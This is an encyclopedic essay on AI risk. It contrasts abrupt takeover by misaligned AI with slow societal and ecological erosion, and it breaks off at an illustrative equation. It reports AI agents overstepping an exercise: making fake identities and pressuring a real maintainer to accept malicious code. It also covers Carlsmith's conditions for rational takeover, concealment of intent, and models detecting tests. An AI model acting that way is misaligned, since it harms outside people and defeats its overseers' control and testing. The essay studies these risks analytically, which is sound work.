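# Slow Degradation and Sudden Catastrophe as Framings of AI Risk

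## Two ways of describing how AI could go wrong

Researchers disagree about how a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would unfold. Much of the work in AI safety, the field that aims to keep AI systems controllable and harmless, is preparation for an abrupt event, such as a powerful system turning against its operators. Researchers in ecology and sustainability science more often describe a slow process in which societies hand over more and more essential work to machines and lose the ability to cope when something goes wrong.

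Imagine a dry region that grows its food with water from one network of pumps and canals. In one version of its future, the water authority gives access to the pump controls to an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. The agent is pursuing a goal that nobody quite intended, and stopping the pumps helps it reach that goal. Within a day the pumps have stopped, the operators' passwords no longer work and the summer's crop is dying.

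In the other version, the authority automates the network piece by piece over twenty years, and no program misbehaves. Software schedules the water and recommends the one crop variety that yields the most. Operators who could run the pumps by hand retire, and nobody replaces them. Farms sell storage tanks they no longer seem to need, and smallholders who cannot afford the software sell their land to neighbours who can. Yields rise nearly every year. Then a drought slightly outside anything in the software's records hits, and the harvest fails, though the region used to survive droughts of this kind.

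The crops die in both stories, but the remedies have little in common. Stricter testing of the agent might have prevented the one-day shutdown but would not have helped with the drought. To withstand the drought, the region needed spare tanks, several crop varieties and people who still knew how the pumps worked.

The *sudden-catastrophe framing* is the view that the main danger from AI is an abrupt, identifiable event, typically caused by a misaligned or misused system. The *slow-degradation framing* is the view that the main danger is a long decline in the capacities that keep societies and ecosystems working, whether or not it ends in collapse. Someone who takes both dangers seriously still has to decide which deserves more attention and money.

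### Basic terms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss). If a medical chatbot has a 1% chance per consultation of giving advice that leads to a $500,000 liability claim, the expected cost is $5,000. A broader definition works better for comparing the two framings. *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, by Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), treats risk as a measure of "the probability and severity of adverse effects". This leaves open whether the harm comes as an event at all, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

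An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers many outcomes short of extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists some: survivors of a nuclear war who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a world dictatorship that technology makes permanent, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people for good.

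*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. The agent at the pumps is misaligned, but the scheduling software in the drought story is not, because it did what the authority asked.

*Systemic risk* arises from interactions in a network rather than from a single component. For Galaz and colleagues, the network includes people, machines and the natural environment, and the danger is that a disruption in one part spreads to the others. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

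*Distributional harm* comes from how gains and losses are divided, and it can occur even when the total or average improves. Galaz and colleagues report that automation appears to be most profitable on large farms, which can spread its fixed costs over many acres and save more on labour. A country's harvest can therefore grow while its smallholders go out of business.

### Where the two traditions came from

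The slow-degradation framing comes from ecology and from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. Ecologists wanted to know why a lake or a fishery can look healthy for decades and then change abruptly. Kasirzadeh traces systems analysis to Ludwig von Bertalanffy in the 1960s, followed by Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows. Sustainability researchers applied these ideas to AI when machine learning began to spread into farming, forestry and fishing. The published version of the Galaz paper, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), lists four systemic risks in these sectors: biased algorithms that allocate resources unfairly, unequal access and benefits, failures that cascade from one system to the next, and efficiency gains that reduce resilience. *Resilience* is the size of disturbance a system can absorb while keeping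 its basic functions and structure.

Kasirzadeh traces the worry about machines taking control from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, through the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Irving J. Good, to Bostrom, whose work turned it into a systematic study of existential risk. Machine learning contributed the idea of AI as an agent. In reinforcement learning, developers train a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions in some environment, which raises the question of what the program will do to get more reward. Kasirzadeh suggests that this model shaped the existential-risk debate, while researchers on AI's social harms looked at a wider range of systems.

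The two groups overlap. One of Galaz's co-authors, Seth Baum, works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. But the survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit shows a division of labour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, which cover labour markets and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition omits both to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it still covers some slow social harms but not harm to ecosystems.

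### Decisive events and whimpers

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines the sudden-catastrophe framing precisely in *The Precipice*. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes as the conventional view, Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events whose harms add up to something terrible. On this account, an existential catastrophe is the moment when humanity fails and the course of its history is settled.

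A decisive catastrophe can happen slowly. An essay from Convergence Analysis, a research group, collects passages in which Ord allows for slow disasters. Ord's central worry about climate change is that present actions may "all but lock in such a disaster for the future". Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years include any catastrophe whose point of no return falls within the century, however late the damage comes. Ord would even count a permanent freeze at today's level of civilisation as a catastrophe, and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's future.

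For Ord, the event is the closing-off of better futures. The drought story is hard to fit to that idea because its decisive moment could be the day the rain stopped, the day the last trained operator retired or the day the tanks went, and none of these is convincing alone.

One of the definitions that Greaves surveys copes better with such a case. It compares two dates and asks how far the expected value of humanity's future fell between them, where expected value is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its objective chance. With immediate extinction as the zero point, an existential catastrophe has occurred if

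V₁ − V₂ > α × V₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected values at the earlier and the later date and α is a large fraction. Greaves mentions 90% for α and thinks 50% also reasonable. Nothing in the formula limits the time between the dates. Suppose humanity's prospects shrink by a quarter every decade. No single decade meets the condition, even with α at 50%. After ten decades about 6% of the original value is left, and the century as a whole meets it at 90%. A catastrophe can thus be made of steps none of which is one, which Ord's wording rules out. Greaves leans towards a different definition, based on the evidence available to whoever is judging, partly because it is unclear which level of scientific description should supply the objective chances.

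Existential-risk writing had a place for slow disasters from early on. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes in 2002:

- *Bangs*: intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
- *Crunches*: human life continues but never reaches a "posthuman" stage, Bostrom's term for a civilisation with far greater powers than the present one.
- *Shrieks*: a posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
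- *Whimpers*: a posthuman civilisation arises and then develops in a direction that leads "gradually but irrevocably" to the loss of nearly everything people value.

Bostrom worried most about a whimper caused by evolution. In a race to colonise space, for example, selection would favour whatever spends all its resources on spreading further, and other values would gradually disappear. This might take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it mattered for present policy because near-term choices may put civilisation on a course that nobody can later change.

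A whimper differs from the decline that sustainability researchers describe, because it starts only after a posthuman civilisation exists. Bostrom listed resource depletion and ecological destruction under crunches, which he judged much less probable than bangs. He placed biodiversity loss and the build-up of air pollution among hazards he considered very unlikely to cause a terminal global disaster. His scheme included slow catastrophes but gave little weight to ecological decline.

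### Speed, intent, severity and reversibility

Disputes between the two framings often conflate four questions that have to be answered separately: how fast the harm arrives, whether an agent intends it, how severe it is, and whether anyone can reverse it.

The speed of a harm does not show whether anyone intended it, although it is easy to picture sudden harm as deliberate and slow harm as nobody's doing. An accidental nuclear war would be sudden. A company that uses data from its farming software to tie growers into unfavourable contracts, a concern that Galaz and colleagues report, does slow harm on purpose. Misaligned agents are harder to classify, because an agent may cause damage as a means to some other goal, without anything like malice. Whether that counts as intent matters less than the practical difference that an agent, unlike a drought, can work around the people who try to stop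 it.

Bostrom's scheme is still useful for judging severity. It grades a risk by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity, which is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope and "terminal" if they cannot. Only a risk that is both global and terminal is existential. Many sudden disasters would not meet this test, including a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan or a conventional world war, though either could be terminal for the cities or peoples it struck. The shutdown at the pumps is a local disaster from which the region could recover with grain from elsewhere.

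Slow harm can be as bad as a sudden catastrophe. Besides extinction and unrecoverable collapse, Ord describes "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". In a 2019 talk, he used the phrase "world in chains" for one such outcome, in which a totalitarian regime lasts indefinitely. Such outcomes require *lock-in*, a state of affairs that resists correction even when most people would want to change it, but they don't require a crash.

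A loss can also be severe without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people within one century, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, even though it would end. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Greaves would still call a world dictatorship an existential catastrophe if there were a 1% chance of overthrowing it. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes it will fall. People in a slow decline can similarly be unable to tell whether they have passed the point of no return.

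### Three patterns over time

Most scenarios in this literature follow one of three patterns. In a *sudden catastrophe*, life is more or less normal until an event ruins it. Bostrom's "bangs" fit this pattern, as does the agent at the pumps.

The drought story is an example of *slow erosion ending in sudden collapse*. Weakness accumulates while output looks healthy, until a shock that the system would once have absorbed makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis about AI follows this pattern, with partial recoveries along the way. The final days of such a collapse can look identical to a sudden catastrophe. Anyone who began watching the region in its last summer would blame the weather, and would need records from the previous twenty years to see what had changed.

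Slow loss can also happen with no collapse at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth, perhaps by owning capital or receiving state payments, while the share of income that goes to human labour drifts towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Gross domestic product keeps growing, which may hide the shift. In the imagined region, the drought never comes and harvests stay good, but the residents gradually lose any say over what the land grows and where the water goes. Someone who cares only about having enough to eat would find little wrong with this. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose themselves.

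## Sudden catastrophe from misaligned AI

The agent at the pumps did local damage from which the region could recover. Researchers who expect a sudden catastrophe fear the same kind of failure in a system powerful enough to take control from humanity as a whole. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become extremely capable.
2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human interests.
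3. Those goals, like most others, give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People fail to correct the system in time.
5. The result is permanent.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it chooses its actions by what they are likely to bring about, whether or not it is conscious. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts three outcomes as a failure to survive: extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which AI systems dominate so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not count a milder outcome in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

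### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The argument for the second premise starts from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, making a chess program better at chess does not change its goal of winning. The thesis implies that even a highly intelligent system might not work out what is good and then do it.

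Orthogonality only shows that a highly intelligent system with terrible goals is possible, not how likely it is. Developers do not pick goals at random, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has compared reasoning as if they did to arguing that a car probably won't run because most arrangements of car parts don't. Showing that such a system is likely also requires the premise that training cannot shape a system's goals precisely enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined the classic argument in detail, regards that as an open empirical question. Cappelen and colleagues give a separate reason to expect conflict. Resources are scarce and people intend to keep AI under control, so people would often be obstacles to a system with goals of its own.

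The third premise is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. An agent at the pumps that aims to raise the recorded harvest would run them quite differently from one that aims to save electricity, but both would do better with secure access to the controls, and both would fail if an operator switched them off. Bostrom's extreme example is an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive, because nobody would take over the world to be slightly surer of a paperclip unless doing so required giving up almost nothing.

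### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises: AI becomes extremely powerful, and if it does, it destroys humanity. They then ask how people could still be around in a few thousand years, and find four main "survival stories", in each of which a particular premise fails.

| Survival story | What happens | Premise that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
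| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Extreme capability | Recent progress has been fast, with great talent and money behind it |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Extreme capability | The whole world has to agree, though each party gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity | Conflicting goals | Scarcity and human plans for control set people and AI at odds |
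| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Failure to correct | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

Some defenders of a technical plateau say that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities rather than a single quantity that can grow without limit. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, since millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be enough. Other defenders doubted that larger language models would ever learn to plan. That objection is weaker now that AI agents pursue plans over many steps, as the incident described below shows.

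A cultural plateau would require a ban that holds for thousands of years. If the ban covered only systems above some level of ability, people would keep arguing about where the line fell. A ban on all machine learning would be easier to define but would mean giving up a great deal. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that anyone hoping for this outcome should prepare to use AI accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban.

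The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Disaster requires every layer to fail, so its probability is

P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that a layer fails, given that the layers before it have already failed. Someone who gives every layer even odds arrives at about 6%. Someone who trusts every layer at 90% arrives at 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk.

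The words "given that" matter a great deal because a system whose bad goals survived alignment training may also be harder to oversee. Its goals may have survived because it behaves well whenever someone is checking, and the same behavior makes oversight less reliable. If oversight then works only half the time instead of 90% of the time, the optimist's estimate rises fivefold.

None of the four stories has humanity regain control after losing it. The argument that the loss would be permanent is that a system able to take over could also prevent a revolt. This is plausible if the system is vastly superior to humans, but much less plausible if the systems win narrowly and still depend on human labour.

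### When taking over would be rational

Even a system with bad goals might have no reason to seize power. Carlsmith lists what must be true before it would. The system must be able to make plans, and it must act on them and stick with them long enough to carry them out. It must consider takeover as an option. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to help it achieve them. For example, an assistant that cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

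If all this holds, the decision depends on five quantities, which Carlsmith combines in a rough calculation of expected value. In symbols, an attempt is rational if

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, A is the value it places on the world after a successful takeover, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best option that involves no takeover.

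Suppose a system is fairly content and values not attempting a takeover (B) at 90, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed one at 0. If it has no inhibitions, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 90%. If its dislike of lying or killing lowers the value of an attempt by 20 points, it should never try, because even certain success would be worth only 80, which is less than B.

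If takeover is very easy, the system is certain to succeed and has so many routes open that it can find one that violates none of its inhibitions. The condition then reduces to A > B, and the slightest preference for being in charge is enough to motivate takeover. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rely heavily on this case. A common objection to training inhibitions into AI is that a clever system will find a way around them, for example by misleading people without meeting its own definition of a lie. This objection also assumes that the system has many routes to choose from.

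So the argument is powerful for overwhelmingly capable systems and unclear for those that would have to take real risks. In the unclear cases, people can change the result by improving security so that the AI's attempt is more likely to fail, or by training stronger inhibitions. They can also raise B by making cooperation attractive, which is close to what Cappelen and colleagues recommend to those who favour the alignment story.

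### Why proponents expect it to be sudden

Proponents expect capabilities to grow quickly once AI systems can do AI research, because each improvement would then speed up the next. Bengio and colleagues treat this as one of several possibilities through 2030, alongside a slowdown and steady progress at current rates. Some evidence suggests that rapid growth has become less remote. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far the company Anthropic had automated its own research by mid-July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

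Concealment is another reason the change could be sudden, and it follows from the inequality above. A system that puts its chance of success at 60% does best to cooperate for now, as does one that puts it at 89%, so the two look the same to observers. Once the estimate passes 90%, the system stops cooperating. A smooth rise in capability can therefore produce an abrupt change in conduct, even without explosive growth. To see the change coming, observers would need to know the system's estimate, which a system that is waiting has strong reason to hide.

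The last reason is that developers may not get a second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but after a successful AI takeover nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Developers also can't test the decisive case in advance, because a system that could not take over during a test faces different incentives from one that could. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

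The argument could hold without several of these assumptions. Superintelligence is unnecessary if many less capable systems would be enough. The argument also does not depend on a single system, although Carlsmith notes that researchers have given far less attention to cases in which many AIs must cooperate, and each would have to share the gains. If capabilities grow slowly, concealment can still bring a sudden break, but people have longer to study weaker systems first. If systems misbehave openly, people get warnings, and the argument then requires another explanation for why nobody acts on them, such as competition between companies or states.

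Without both rapid growth and concealment, there is little reason to expect a sudden catastrophe. People would see the danger approaching over years, as in the slower scenarios in later sections. The case for an existential catastrophe also depends on the assumptions that the system's goals conflict with people's and that people could not reverse its takeover. Without a conflict of goals, a powerful system has no reason to act against people, although someone misusing it might still direct it to. A takeover that people could reverse after ten years would be terrible, but probably not an existential catastrophe.

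### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations. The exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models, was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To test the limits of what the models could do, staff had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

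In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise, with 19 unsanctioned actions in all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had been neither told to deceive anyone nor told not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but it also broke the rules in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. No agent tried to break out of AISI's isolated environment.

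In October AISI (2026) published an investigation into the model's role in the incident. Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have innocently mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the episode. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying all the responses, or asked it directly about the target.

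With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it returned to the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

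The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to finish assigned tasks, but they had no access to the details of the model's training and could not confirm the cause.

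They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of samples. When Mythos 5 did not try, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it would attack more often if attacking were easier.

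The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because those models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, and they may have behaved well for that reason. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that the results of its own actions were fabricated, so its conduct may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, and much of the analysis relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

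The evidence for the takeover argument is mixed. It supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, since an agent with a dull technical task acquired false identities and pressured a stranger because doing so was useful. It also shows that a model can describe a constraint correctly and then ignore it while working, which is a problem for anyone relying on a model's inhibitions to restrain it.

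Mythos 5 showed no sign of wanting power for any purpose beyond the exercise. It acted clumsily, before success was likely, and got caught. Agents like this give people warning, unlike the agent in the classic argument. Under that argument, the more worrying finding is how often newer models recognise that they are being tested.

Other searches have found less. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after an outside partner's test environment mistakenly gave them internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research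 while acting as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. When AISI gave models sabotage already under way in a later round, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says that they probably lack strong abilities to do covert harm, that it would probably have noticed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from any misalignment that remains. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog.

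On 20 October METR published an outside assessment of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

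The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If they are right, people were safe from these models mainly because the first premise of the argument did not yet hold. In Cappelen and colleagues' terms, humanity was relying on a plateau that nobody had arranged and that developers were working to end. A safety case of this kind has to be redone for each more capable model. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its report that relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

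### Objections

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI that wiped out humanity would lose its own electricity, because AI depends on people for energy, raw materials, chips and repairs. Before a superintelligent system could do without humans, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. That would take a long time, and people could see each step and intervene. They could also notice and oppose a government's decision to hand control of weapons of mass destruction to machines. In the meantime, the paper argues, a superintelligence would recognize that it needs people and try to preserve them.

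Concealment does little to answer this objection, because even a system that hid its intentions could not hide a fully automated mining industry. A better reply is that people often see a checkpoint and continue anyway. AISI, for example, accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Companies and states in a race have stronger reasons than AISI to keep going.

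Proponents can also reply that an AI system that needed miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. It could still dominate them, and Cappelen and colleagues would count the resulting loss of autonomy as a failure to survive. The dependence objection therefore seriously weakens the case for overnight extinction in an economy like today's, but has much less force against the case for a sudden loss of control.

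Some objections made in 2023 rested on what AI could not yet do. Richards and colleagues described models as easily fooled and prone to errors in causal reasoning. They also thought that the way to address manipulation by a superintelligence was to tackle AI-assisted social engineering, which was then often the work of human scammers. In the AISI incident of July 2026, an agent devised a social engineering scheme without a human scammer behind it. Ordinary human caution defeated the scheme, as Richards and colleagues would have hoped. Their point about robots and factories still holds, since everything in the incident took place on computers.

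They also object that the scenario is speculative, and compare the case for prioritising it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If a possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to put it ahead of every other problem. Cappelen and colleagues reply that anyone who expects humanity to survive is relying on a plateau, a ban, alignment or oversight, and that these stories are speculative too. This is fair, but it does not show that the danger is large. A sceptic may believe that several of the layers will probably hold without knowing which.

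The comparison with Pascal fails if the probability is anywhere near the 6% that even odds would give, because people take precautions against far smaller risks without appealing to infinity. If the probability is closer to one in ten thousand, setting priorities means comparing uses of money, laws and attention, and Richards and colleagues have a serious point about what else those could do. They did not want the research to stop, and in 2023 they supported work on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without an engineer's intent. AISI's staff found themselves doing this three years later.

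## How slow erosion can end in collapse

A system can also collapse without any agent working against it, as in the drought story. Ecologists have studied such collapses in lakes, forests and fisheries for more than fifty years.

### Resilience and stability

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that earlier work had treated as one. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist. Some later writers, including Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) in their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, call the speed of return "engineering resilience" and the size of the disturbance a system can absorb "ecological resilience".

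A system can have high resilience and low stability, or the reverse. Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks conifers in eastern Canada. It is very rare for decades at a time, but when a run of dry years coincides with large stands of mature balsam fir, its numbers explode and it destroys much of the fir. Holling reported six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. Each outbreak makes room for spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir then grows back. The insect population is extremely unstable, yet the forest keeps the same species century after century, which Holling attributed to the outbreaks.

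Before 1930, crews on the North American Great Lakes fished intensively for sturgeon, herring and whitefish. Catches stayed high for a long time, then dropped suddenly, and the fish did not come back when the fishing eased. Holling warned that managing for maximum sustained yield, the largest catch a stock can supply year after year, may make a system steadier but less resilient.

Barriers between the parts of a system can also help it persist. Holling describes a laboratory experiment with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they hunt. When the animals could move freely through the enclosure, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters put up barriers, both species persisted, because mites from one patch could resettle another where they had died out.

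### Lake Veluwe

One of the best-documented cases of collapse and recovery is Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers about 30 square kilometres and is 1.5 metres deep on average. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analysed more than thirty years of measurements from the lake. In the early 1960s the water was clear, and meadows of stoneworts, a plant-like kind of alga, covered much of the bottom. But sewage works and farm streams were adding phosphorus, which feeds the microscopic algae that cloud the water.

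Phosphorus was the *slow variable* in this lake, a condition that changes gradually and determines how a system responds to shocks. In 1969 its concentration was already above 0.20 milligrams per litre, but much of the stonewort cover remained. Within about two years the stonewort was gone. The water turned murky, and dense blooms of cyanobacteria returned every year.

In 1979 the authorities cut the inflow of phosphorus by about two-thirds and began flushing the lake in winter. Phosphorus and algae soon fell to roughly a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream stirred up the bare sediment. The first stoneworts came back only around 1990, by which time phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre. Commercial fishing removed about two-thirds of the bream between 1993 and 1998. The stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels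 returned and filtered the water, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear.

The plants vanished above 0.20 milligrams and returned below 0.10. Ecologists call this *hysteresis*, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The lake had crossed a *threshold*, a point past which a system changes state and does not change back when the pressure eases slightly.

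Hysteresis comes from feedback. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how a shallow lake tends to stay clear or murky once it is in either state. Clear water lets in the light that underwater plants need, and the plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment, taking up nutrients and sheltering the tiny animals that eat algae. In murky water the plants cannot grow, so waves and fish keep stirring up the mud, and the fish eat those tiny animals.

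Dredging and record rainfall clouded the recovered lake again in 2002, but the water was clear from 2003, as one would expect of a resilient system. Still, Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove that a lake has alternative stable states. They had to estimate the plant cover of the early and mid 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants, and nitrogen may also have delayed the recovery.

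The event that triggers a collapse can be unrelated to the slow variable. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) describe coral reefs where dense populations of one sea urchin species kept algae in check. When a disease struck the urchins, algae rapidly overgrew the reefs. Someone looking only at the final year would blame the disease and miss the slow change that had made the reefs vulnerable.

### How common thresholds are

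Other lakes may not behave like Veluwe. An Australian working group reviewed 135 freshwater ecosystem papers whose titles or keywords mentioned sudden change. This selection favoured papers that found thresholds, but the group still found little evidence of shifts between alternative stable states, except in some shallow lakes in temperate climates (Capon, 2015).

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) then challenged the shallow lake example as well, in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*. They used data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States and measured algae by the pigment chlorophyll-a. If lakes settle into either a clear or a murky state, averaging over several years should remove the noise and leave two separate groups, but they found only one. Lakes with more phosphorus had more algae. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus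 explained 70% of the variation in algae when they used single years and 83% when they used five-year averages.

This is strong evidence against the textbook account, but it does not contradict what happened at Veluwe. The algae there also declined promptly when phosphorus did. The plants and the clarity of the water lagged behind, and a study of chlorophyll would largely miss that delay.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes for *critical transitions*, abrupt shifts in which a small change in conditions tips a system into another stable state. O'Brien and colleagues analysed plant and animal plankton separately and classified four of the 18 records as critical transitions. No lake had one in both groups. Several other records contained abrupt changes that failed one or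 more of the tests, for instance because the lake showed no hysteresis. They call their classifications a best guess, since hysteresis becomes visible only if conditions have at least partly improved again.

Thresholds like Veluwe's, or at least something very like them, therefore exist, but ecosystems do not normally change by crossing one. A claim that a particular system has such a threshold needs evidence from that system.

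### A model with numbers

A short equation shows how a system with a threshold can lose most of its resilience while its condition hardly changes:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the system's condition, with higher values better, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The quantity a represents background conditions. It is the slow variable, like phosphorus in the lake, except that lower values of a are worse. The model is illustrative, its numbers have no units, and nobody has fitted them to a lake or a society.

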